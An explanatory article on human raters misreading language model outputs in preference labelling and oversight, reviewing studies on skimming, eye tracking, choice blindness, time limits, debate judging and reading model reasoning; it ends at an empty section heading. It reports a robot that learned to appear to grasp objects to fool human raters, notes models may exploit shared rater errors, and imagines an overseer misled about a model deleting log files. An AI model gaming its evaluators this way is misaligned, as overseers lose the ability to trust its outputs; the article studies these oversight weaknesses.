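# Human misreading of model outputs in preference data and oversight

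## What counts as misreading a model's output, and why does it matter for training?

Companies that develop large language models pay people, called raters (or "annotators" or "labelers" in much of the literature), to read and judge the models' answers. The companies use these judgements to train later models and to decide whether a model is good enough, or safe enough, to release. One error raters make is misreading, which means judging a response based on a mistaken understanding of what its text says or implies.

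Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks how to end it early. The lease requires two months' notice in every case and, on top of that, either a fee or a replacement tenant. The chatbot produces this response:

> You can leave early if you give two months' notice and pay a fee or find a new tenant.

It also produces a shorter one, which leaves out the replacement tenant: "You can leave early with two months' notice and a fee." Two raters, Ana and Ben, compare the responses with the lease in front of them. Ana reads the longer response as requiring notice plus either a fee or a replacement tenant. That agrees with the lease, so she marks it as better because it is more complete. Ben reads it as requiring either notice and a fee, or just a replacement tenant. On his reading, a tenant who finds a replacement can leave without notice, which is false, so he picks the shorter response.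 Ana and Ben know the same things and want the same things from an answer, so their labels differ only because they understood one sentence differently.

### How a judgement becomes a reward

Ana's verdict forms a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a rater's label marking the better one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen response only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Raters often answer on a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". But developers commonly reduce this to a bare choice before training, and the resulting label doesn't include Ana's reason for choosing.

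Asking a person about every response a model produces in training would cost far too much. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response raters would prefer. It gives each response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores a and b, then

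P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The higher A's score is above B's, the more likely a rater is to choose A. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 2*, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

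Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers collected comparisons from raters, fitted a reward model, and trained the summarising model against it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. They could then repeat the cycle with fresh summaries. They usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, which meant that no other raters could outvote someone like Ana. On a subset with three labels per comparison, taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%.

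Her label raises the score of the ambiguous sentence regardless of how she interpreted it. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. That assumption is reasonable for accidental clicks, but it fits less well when most readers misread a sentence in the same way. Shared errors affect the reward differently from scattered ones, and a model may learn to exploit the shared ones.

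RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining on web text. Lambert's *RLHF Book* lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the rater with automatic checks of correctness, in mathematics for example. People still have to read outputs to judge what such checks can't, such as tone, helpfulness and much of safety. Companies also use the same side-by-side screens to compare finished models, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends its doubts about human ratings to benchmarks, content moderation and the scoring of harmful outputs. Misreading in these settings may not corrupt any training data, but it can cause a bad output to be accepted as a good one.

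### Three forms of misreading

The crudest form of misreading occurs when a rater skips part of a response and the judgement rests on a false assumption about that part. Skipping alone doesn't count, since a rater may sensibly stop halfway through a response that is plainly the worse of the two. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the responses so that raters had to uncover the words with the mouse, and found that raters disproportionately skipped the later parts. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who saw the same useless response twice, a word-for-word repetition of the user's prompt, and scored it 47 on one occasion and 1 on the other, on a 100-point scale. They infer that the 47 came from careless reading, which seems the most likely explanation.

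A rater can also read every word but put them together wrongly. Ben and Ana both did this, though Ana's case is more awkward because her reading matches the lease. The sentence itself is ambiguous, and a tenant might well read it as Ben did. If Ana would mark the response down on noticing this, hers is a favourable misreading, one that makes a response seem better to a reader than it would if they understood it. She had read the lease first and probably supplied its meaning without noticing. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this by having raters write "naive interpretations" of each summary before seeing the original post, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

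The remaining form of misreading is treating an inference that the wording invites as something the response stated. Suppose a model is asked whether a supplement works and answers, "Researchers tested it in a trial of 2,000 adults." That may be true, but many readers will take it to mean that the trial went well, which the response never claimed. Stiennon and colleagues asked their raters to watch for this, and a summary earned full marks for accuracy only if it had no "misleading implications". It is hard to decide which inferences count as misreadings, though, because ordinary conversation depends on such inferences, and a rater who refused to draw any would also misread many responses.

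### Bad labels with other causes

Some raters understand a response perfectly but lack the knowledge to judge it. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's late-2019 debate experiments, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect answers. One of their test questions asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. A layperson can understand the answer "the level rises" without knowing whether it is correct.

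A rater may also lack the evidence needed to judge an output. Without the source document, even an expert who reads carefully cannot tell whether a summary is faithful.

Raters with different tastes can give conflicting labels without anyone making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters diverged on more than 30% of examples in two large preference datasets. Length was the most common cause, present in 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and people differ on which answer they prefer. Errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24% of the sampled disagreements. These shares are a poor guide to how common misreading is, because the researchers inferred the causes from the pairs themselves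 and did not include misreading among their ten categories. If a rater chose the short answer after failing to follow the long one, the choice would look to the researchers like a preference for brevity.

A response may contain an invented fact that even a careful reader would believe. If a model makes up a plausible court case, complete with a year and a judge, a rater who accepts it has read the sentence correctly but believed something false.

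### Where the boundaries blur, and a test

These causes overlap. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) observes that limits on time, attention or care can have the same effect as missing evidence. A rater with half a minute, for example, may not reach the last third of a long answer. The paper classes careless mistakes among the problems that better practice could address, and the fact that people can be misled among the fundamental limits of RLHF. Misreading includes both kinds of problem. Knowledge also affects reading, since someone who does not know the word "contraindicated" will misread a sentence whose meaning depends on it. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotator. It lists ambiguity under the data and errors under the annotator,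 and both are needed to explain Ana's case.

A workable test for misreading is to show the rater the passage again, explain what it states and what it leaves open without adding facts or arguments, and ask for a new label. If the rater changes the label, the first one rested on a misreading. The layperson in the ice cube example would keep theirs because they don't know the physics, and the rater who likes short answers would keep theirs because it reflects taste. The rater who believed in the invented court case would also keep theirs, since they would have to look the case up to learn that it doesn't exist.

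The nearest precedent is *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which studied inference rather than preference rating. Four annotators labelled 500 items, deciding whether one statement made another true, false or undecided, and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed. In one item, they read that the price of a newspaper insert "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and had to decide whether an insert can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "false" because the text gave 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected the explanation, while two others accepted it. The rejection was right, because "as low as" gives a minimum price and no maximum.

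Annotators later did not endorse about 11% of their own explanations, and 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that the annotators who chose it no longer supported. The researchers drew the items from a collection known for disagreement, so the rate will not carry over to ordinary rating work. Not every withdrawn label was a misreading. Some may have come from misclicks or misunderstood instructions, and the annotators had seen one another's reasons before withdrawing their support.

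Two other findings call for caution with the test, because people also change their labels when nobody has shown them anything. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of them. The figure was 59% for comparisons where they had at first called one response slightly better. Some of these changes may come from misreading on one of the two days, but many are probably due to weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored an exchange of hellos 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, although such an exchange contains little to misread.

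People also go along with what they see on the screen. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 participants choose between two responses and then, on some trials, showed them the one they had rejected as if it were their choice. In 91% of these trials they did not object, and many justified the response they had rejected. A rater who changes a label after a correction may therefore be agreeing with the experimenter rather than understanding the sentence differently. A fair version of the test would ask some raters again without correcting them, and give others false corrections on passages they had understood, to see how many changed their labels anyway.

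Discussion between raters is a looser version of the same test. The crowdsourcing system *Cicero* (2018) let workers argue in real time and point out each other's oversights and misconceptions. Researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Stiennon and colleagues do not separate what people noticed during these discussions from what they were persuaded of, so the whole rise cannot be attributed to corrected misreading.

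### The robot that seemed to grasp

An early case of training on mistaken judgements involved video rather than text. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on human comparisons of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Raters spent three to five seconds on an average pair. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned instead to hold its gripper between the camera and the object. In a flat video, this was hard to tell from a real grasp. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

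Much of this carries over to text. The raters judged honestly by what they thought they saw, their approval went into the reward, and training then favoured appearing to grasp the object over grasping it. The remedy was also to change the display, not the raters. But the clip gave the robot's raters too little information to judge depth, so watching it again more carefully would have helped little, if at all, whereas Ben and Ana had both readings of the lease sentence in front of them the whole time. A remedy for misreading therefore has to get people to take in words that are already on the page, rather than supply missing information as the white lines did.

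## Do raters read the whole of what they rate?

Ana and Ben read the sentence about the lease, but many raters leave part of a response unread. The most detailed record of what raters skip is PreferRead, the dataset from the blurred-text experiment by de Langis and colleagues.

The study's dataset holds 1,000 preference pairs, each judged by three people. The researchers drew the pairs at random from the "helpful" half of a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, leaving out the longest tenth. The average item had a prompt of 84 words and two responses of 130 to 142 words. The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers as raters through Prolific, a website that supplies study participants. They paid each rater $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs, and told them to read the dialogue and both responses carefully.

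### What the raters uncovered

The study blurred the text and counted a word as read if the pointer rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, raters covered 59% of the prompt and 55% of the responses. They may have taken in more than that, because people pass quickly over words like "a" and "the" even when they read attentively. The totals are hard to interpret because the study gives no figure for how much a thorough reader would cover under the same blur.

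The position of the skipped words is stronger evidence, because raters rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more and more as it went on. If they had skipped only small words, the skips would have been spread evenly through the text.

Raters also skipped more words in the response they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). (These counts must use a stricter definition of skipping than the coverage figures do, since 45% of a 130-word response is nearly 60 words.) De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. Stopping early does harm when a response begins clumsily but goes on to give the better answer.

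Raters returned to text they had already left in 54% of trials. They returned to the chosen response in 38%, the prompt in 26% and the rejected response in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen response last, which the researchers interpret as a final check before submitting. Such a check could expose a favourable misreading, but raters did not return to the chosen response in most trials, and a rater who has mostly decided may be looking for confirmation.

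### Why agreement cannot settle the matter

In PreferRead, raters who read less did not disagree more. Average coverage was 58% among pairs of raters who agreed and 57% among pairs who disagreed, a difference that chance could easily explain. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality.

The "necessarily" is important, because raters can agree on a mistake. Suppose response A looks better than response B until its last sentence, which contains a serious error. Raters who reach that sentence choose B, and raters who stop earlier choose A. If a share p of raters reach it, two raters picked at random agree with probability

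p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement is 82% whether nine in ten raters read the ending or only one in ten does, but in the second case most of the agreement is on the wrong response. If nobody reads the ending, agreement is perfect. PreferRead's raters tended to skip the same region, the later part of each response, so agreement on the wrong response is a realistic worry. The comparison also averages over all the pairs, including many where the ending probably made no difference to which response was better, and these would dilute any harm in the rest.

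Raters often dwelt on different words. De Langis and colleagues compared the words on which each rater spent more than a very short time. When two raters agreed, both had dwelt on only 16% of the words that at least one of them had dwelt on. When they disagreed, the figure was 13%. One rater may therefore catch a phrase that another misses, which is a reason to collect several labels for each pair of responses.

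Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The raters' choices matched the labels in Anthropic's dataset 59% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had reported 63% agreement with their own raters, so the unusual interface does not seem to have made people much less consistent on this material.

Raters who agreed re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often. Disagreeing raters also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. People are likely to both hesitate and disagree when two responses are about equally good, so this difference doesn't show that slow reading produces bad labels.

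A larger gap is that the study did not test comprehension, although the researchers suggest that designers of rating tasks might add questions about the later parts of the text. A resting pointer shows at most that someone saw a word. In one item, a user asks for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other digresses into the uses of mayonnaise, including as a weapon. A rater lingered over the odd phrase about the weapon, then chose that response. The mouse record does not show whether this rater misunderstood the response, enjoyed it or clicked the wrong button.

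The blur also slowed people down. Of the 68 pilot participants who answered a survey about the interface, 20 mentioned the mouse tracking, and seven of these complained about the slower pace. Having to move the mouse to read each word makes skipping more tempting, so PreferRead may overstate how much people skip on an ordinary screen. The researchers also removed the longest items, which may have had the opposite effect because raters are presumably most likely to leave those unfinished.

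### Following the eyes instead of the mouse

Eye tracking doesn't require blurring the text, so readers can see all of it and need to move only their eyes. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as they judged responses from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Participants read and rated two responses, each on its own screen, and then chose between them.

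The conditions favoured careful reading. Every participant had at least a master's degree, the responses averaged only 58 words, and participants could skip up to 15 of their 45 prompts if they felt unqualified to judge them. Even so, their eyes never stopped on 51% of the words. PreferRead's raters did not cover a similar share, 45%, so the blur is probably not the main reason for the low coverage there. Skilled readers also take in many short, predictable words without stopping on them, so the same percentage can come from missing the end of a response or from passing over scattered words like "the" and "a".

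Participants spent more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones, and their eyes stopped on each word more often. Both differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. In PreferRead, people read less of the response they rejected. The two results can both be true, because a reader may puzzle over a confusing phrase and then give up on the rest.

Two details complicate this finding. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took "preferred" and "rejected" from the labels in the original dataset, not from their participants' choices. They also ran the responses through a program that predicts reading times from wording alone. The program also predicted longer times for the rejected responses, though the difference disappeared on the smaller set where all three participants had agreed. Part of the extra time may therefore come from awkward wording rather than from a reader's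 doubts about the answer. The study still suggests that raters do not simply neglect weak responses, and may work harder on the parts they read.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, studied something closer to ordinary chatbot use. Their dataset covers 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers picked a topic they wanted to learn about, asked at least three questions and judged the answers. In about half of the sessions, they compared two answers side by side. As they worked, the website recorded their mouse activity and used the webcam to estimate where they were looking.

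Here too, people paid the most attention to the early part of a response. They reached the end of short responses quickly and then went back over what they had read. With long responses, they advanced more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. They also moved through the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one. They focused on the opening words of the right-hand response, but looked most at an area slightly further down in the left-hand one.

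Readers varied widely around these averages. Some read steadily to the end, some went partway and turned back, and some barely read the response.

The study's main contribution is to show that the further people read into the right-hand response, the more likely they were to prefer it, although the effect levelled off for those who had read very little or nearly all of it. A classifier that used the gaze and mouse records predicted people's preferences correctly 64% of the time, while models given only the text were right about 55% of the time. Chang and colleagues explain the link between reading and preference by saying that people tend to finish a response they like, but it could also be that people who read further find more to like. Either way, people often reject a response after reading less of it than of the one they prefer.

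The dataset probably understates how often people fail to read, because it includes only workers who passed a test of whether they read. Of the 83 workers who took part, 39 fell below the researchers' minimum for gaze data on the responses or for the share of characters viewed. After checking the short summaries that workers wrote of their conversations, the researchers removed 24 of the 83. Some of those 24 may have read the responses but had a bad camera.

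### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

A company can ask raters for their reasons instead of tracking their eyes. But those reasons may be unreliable, since most participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment accepted a response they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

Each of the 50 participants chose the better response in 20 pairs, with no response longer than 500 characters. For half of the pairs, the next screen showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of these cases per participant, the response shown was the one they had rejected. The screen had no A or B label and did not show the pair again, so participants could notice the swap only by remembering what they had chosen.

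Of the 50 participants, 39 never reported a swap. Language models sorted the 200 justifications written after a swap by the response each one drew on, and Wu describes a manual check of the results.

| What the justification drew on | Number of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant said it was the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response shown in its place | 42 | 21% |
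| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

The writers of the 69 justifications in the second row had read the original response well enough to remember something specific about it, so this result does not prove that raters do not read. If they failed to read anything, it was the justification screen, where they had no reason to expect a different text. Others may have noticed the swap without saying so. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards although they had never objected during the task.

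The 42 answers in the third row (one participant could give several) are harder to explain. One participant compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose a response that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next screen showed the rejected response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Poor memory would explain this, as would a weak preference or a wish to oblige, since people who are asked what is good about a text will usually find something.

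Weak preferences probably played a large part. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were close. But Wu did not ask how strongly they preferred a response or test what they had understood before choosing, so there is no way to tell how much of the 91% was due to poor reading, poor memory or indifference. The experiment shows that a plausible written reason is weak evidence that a rater read and judged the response in question, but it does not show that people failed to read the responses when they first compared them.

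### How long raters have

Chang and colleagues required participants to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. Commercial rating work often has an upper time limit instead. The German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung describes "average handling time", the time a given type of task should take, as one of the most widely used measures in the industry. The AI company and the vendor that supplies the workers agree on this time, which then determines deadlines.

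Published accounts give only a few actual time limits. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that people who rated Google's early chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task. One of their tasks combined a user's question, a response, and several target sentences with sources. Google warned raters in its instructions that the answers might misrepresent the evidence, which is the kind of fault hurried readers miss. In Fortune (2024), a rater of Google Search results described having a few minutes per task, too little to do the job properly.

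In *digital boss*, a personal blog, Salomons (2026) described timed contract work in which tasks were reassigned to someone else when the worker ran over. Salomons had to rush despite being quick with a computer. This is one person's account and gives no limit in minutes, but it suggests that the practice continued after the early chatbots.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, drew on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States in 2025. More than half of those who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The respondents also included content moderators and search raters as well as people who judge chatbots. Some raters have much more time. Nieman Lab's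 *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes a journalist who reviewed chat histories for the platform Outlier, mostly in 30-minute blocks.

A rough calculation shows when a three-minute limit would matter. PreferRead's raters took 315 to 338 milliseconds per word, or about 184 words a minute, but using the mouse slowed them down. A reasonable round figure for ordinary silent reading is 240 words a minute. The table gives the time needed to read the prompt and both responses once, excluding time for thinking, checking a source or filling in a form.

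| Item | Words | At PreferRead's pace | At 240 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average PreferRead item | 356 | 1 min 56 s | 1 min 29 s |
| Longest PreferRead item | 825 | 4 min 29 s | 3 min 26 s |
| An 84-word prompt with two 400-word responses | 884 | 4 min 49 s | 3 min 41 s |

In three minutes, a rater can read an average PreferRead item once and have at least a minute left to decide. For the longer items, a rater who keeps to the limit has to skip something or read faster than usual. The Bard raters may not have compared two responses in their three minutes, so the table cannot show how much they left unread. It does show that the same limit can be ample for one item and too short for another, so a fixed time per task is a poor fit for responses of very different lengths.

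Pay can also encourage raters to skim, even without a timer. According to the Pulitzer Center, workers at the data company Mindrift are paid per accurately completed task rather than per hour. The accuracy requirement gives them a reason to read carefully, but if a company checks accuracy by comparing raters with one another, it won't notice a passage that all of them skipped. PreferRead paid participants a flat $3, and each had about 3,000 to 3,500 words to read, which takes 16 to 19 minutes at the average pace. That comes to $9 to $11 an hour, not counting time spent on the tutorial, and anyone who skimmed earned more per hour.

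Some contractors may not read the responses at all. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that several people hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The article does not specify whether they used AI to compare responses or to write them, and it does not estimate how many preference labels come from people who never read the text.

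## How often does misreading lead to a wrong judgement?

A misread sentence makes a label wrong only if it changes the rater's judgement. To measure how often that happens, researchers need a task with a known right answer and a way to find out why a judge got it wrong. Two experiments on debate roughly meet both requirements. In a debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one.

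### How judges went wrong in two debate experiments

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, about science fiction stories that averaged about 28,000 characters. Judges saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story. In debates, two people who had read the story each argued for a different answer and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to argue for. Judges decided when they had heard enough, and sessions averaged about 1,000 words. Judges picked the wrong answer in 26% of 96 consultancies and 16% of 154 debates.

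Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with the language model GPT-4-Turbo as debater and adviser. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words. Some judges could ask questions between rounds, while others read a finished transcript. The 21 judges got 161 of 953 judgements wrong. Their error rate was 22% in consultancies and 12% in debates.

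Both teams reviewed the wrong judgements and labelled each with one or more contributing causes. The table shows the labels related to reading, along with the most common cause of wrong judgements in consultancies.

| | Human consultancies | Human debates | GPT-4-Turbo consultancies | GPT-4-Turbo debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements, as a share of all judgements | 26% | 16% | 22% | 12% |
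| **Causes, as a share of wrong judgements** | | | | |
| Judge was inattentive | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Judge misread the question | 4% | 17% | – | – |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Session was confusing even for attentive judges | 4% | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of the adviser | 52% | – | 74% | – |

The percentages for human debaters rest on very few sessions. The accuracy figures imply that judges were wrong in 25 consultancies and 24 debates, so 38% is nine debates and 4% is one session.

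Only some of these labels describe misreading. Khan and colleagues called a judge inattentive for either misreading the debate or failing to notice key evidence. Michael and colleagues used the label when a judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. Taken literally, their definition excludes consultancies with a dishonest adviser, because nobody is making the honest case. Dishonest advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time, so they probably account for most of the consultancies that judges got wrong. The 20% in the first column may therefore be low more because of the definition than because judges read well.

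Misinterpreting the question is a form of misreading, though not of the arguments. Stopping after one round is a different kind of mistake, because the judge decides before the other side has written its rebuttal.

### From shares of mistakes to shares of judgements

In the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo, inattention looks more than twice as common in debates as in consultancies. But these are shares of the mistakes, and judges made fewer mistakes in debates. Multiplying by the error rates gives the share of all judgements that were wrong partly because of inattention:

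- consultancies: 0.22 × 0.11 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%
- debates: 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.030, or 3.0%

The two rates are close, and together they account for between 23 and 29 of the 953 judgements. Inattention causes a larger share of the mistakes in debates mainly because an opponent can bring up evidence that a lone adviser would hide, which removes the largest source of error in consultancies. The same calculation for the human debaters gives 5.2% of consultancies and 5.8% of debates. These higher figures may reflect the different definition, the different judges, or chance, as they come from only 14 sessions.

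Khan and colleagues also used written explanations to identify judges who meant to choose one answer but clicked the other. These misclicks accounted for 3% of the wrong judgements in consultancy and 4% of those in debate, or about half a percent of all judgements. Inattention was therefore roughly four to six times as common as misclicks.

Some of the judges labelled inattentive might have reached the wrong verdict even if they had paid attention. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had chosen its quotations badly, so a judge could have noticed everything in its weak case and still rejected it. The researchers also knew the right answer when they assigned the labels. Evidence seems easier to notice when you know what it proves, so they may have blamed inattention too readily.

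On the other hand, nobody went through the correct judgements to look for misreadings. With only two answers to choose from, a judge who loses the thread and guesses will be right half the time. Let m be the share of judgements that rest on a misreading, and w the share of those that end in a wrong answer. The labels capture only the product, so

m = (share of judgements both wrong and labelled) / w

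If half of the judgements that rested on a misreading were wrong (w = 1/2), the 2.4% and 3.0% imply that about 5% to 6% of all judgements rested on one. If only a quarter were wrong, because judges usually had other evidence to fall back on, the figure is 10% to 12%. Neither experiment measured w. A judge who misreads can still choose the correct label by luck, so the 2.4% and 3.0% are the better guide to how many labels are wrong. The higher figures are more useful for assessing how well the judges read.

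These rates are hard to apply to ordinary rating work. Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed with one another and explained themselves best. Michael and colleagues recruited mostly experienced debaters, paid them by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard. These judges probably read more carefully than a contractor with three minutes per task. But their job was harder, since every debate included a debater trying to mislead them, and the questions came from a set that most people get wrong when they have only 45 seconds with the story. The judges also had quotations to help them decide what to read closely. Of the 16 who answered a survey partway through the GPT-4-Turbo experiment, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

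Most of the mistakes seem to have been scattered across judges and questions, so other judges could outvote them. Several judges answered each question, and when Khan and colleagues pooled their votes, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They leave open whether pooling corrected for lapses by individual judges or for weak arguments in individual debates, but there were few questions that nearly all the judges got wrong.

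### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and people who oversee them may read it to learn how they reached the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences in such a text influenced a later one.

To establish the right answers, the researchers first had two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, write out their reasoning on 15 grade-school maths problems. They then deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the next sentence again with randomness switched off. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. A language model compared the meanings, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 200 sentences they checked by hand.

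Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and asked participants to identify the only one of the four that had influenced the target. Participants also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. They averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant reached 48%. People who took longer over a question did no better, and neither did those who already knew about reasoning texts.

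Participants often agreed on a wrong answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 21% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance and suggests that something in Qwen-3's texts drew readers towards the wrong sentences.

In one question, the model calculates how far James runs each week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that filler the model moves on to something else. Another option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and looks like the obvious source of the target sentence.

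This example also shows a weakness of the measure. Deleting the sentence that restates the problem doesn't remove the number, which is still in the problem itself. The experiment therefore identifies sentences whose deletion changes what the model does, but the model may use others too. A participant who chose the restatement may have been right that the model used it, but wrong about the effect of deleting it.

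The 71% error rate therefore does not measure how often participants misread the text. They could understand every sentence and still answer wrongly, because the text does not show which sentence the model depended on. Most of these mistakes come from not knowing how the model works, which explaining the passage again would not fix.

An overseer can misread a model's output by inferring its reasons from the order of the sentences. Suppose a model writes that the old log files take up space, and then deletes them. The overseer may conclude that it deleted them to save space, although the text doesn't say so. Levy and colleagues found that participants judged this kind of link little better than chance. That result matters most for overseers who clear a model because an innocent reason comes before a suspicious action. It matters less for those looking for an openly stated plan to hide evidence,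 who need to understand only what the text says. The study tested only short arithmetic problems, so whether people do equally badly with longer tasks is unknown.

### What disagreement among raters can reveal

Most preference datasets have no gold label (an answer that a study treats as correct), so researchers cannot count wrong judgements directly. They can count disagreements between raters, which can arise when one rater misreads an output.

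Zhang and colleagues linked 14% of disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second to errors in the responses. Raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second, so errors played a part in disagreements on roughly 5.5% and 5.8% of all pairs, respectively.

Raters may have overlooked errors in some of these pairs, and Zhang and colleagues note that errors can be hard to detect. But raters can also miss an error for reasons other than misreading. One user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain group of integers, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who accepted this probably didn't know the mathematics. The estimate may include such cases, and it leaves out misreadings of responses that contained no errors, so the true figure for misreading could be higher or lower.

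The causes are uncertain. Three of the researchers independently assigned causes to the same 50 examples from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6 (on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha).

Another approach is to check whether raters disagree about the same responses when the task changes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset, with two people judging each pair. Each person rated responses one at a time on a five-point scale and, on another occasion, chose between the same responses side by side.

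Raters mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. The correlation between how far they disagreed on an item in one format and in the other was only 0.2. This suggests that confusing wording was not the main cause of disagreement, since it should have affected the same items in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous regardless of the task.

That is some evidence that badly worded responses don't cause most disagreement, but it is weaker than it looks. With two raters per item, one odd judgement can create a disagreement, and such judgements would lower the correlation even if some responses were confusing. We can also learn little from the result about skipping, which may affect different items on different days, or about misreadings that both raters share.

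The same study also checked whether people's judgements were consistent. In 12% of cases, a person's separate ratings favoured one response but their side-by-side choice favoured the other. Misreading a response on only one of the two occasions could cause such a reversal, but so could a very weak preference. A person who misread a response the same way both times would appear consistent.

### Do the labels measure preferences at all?

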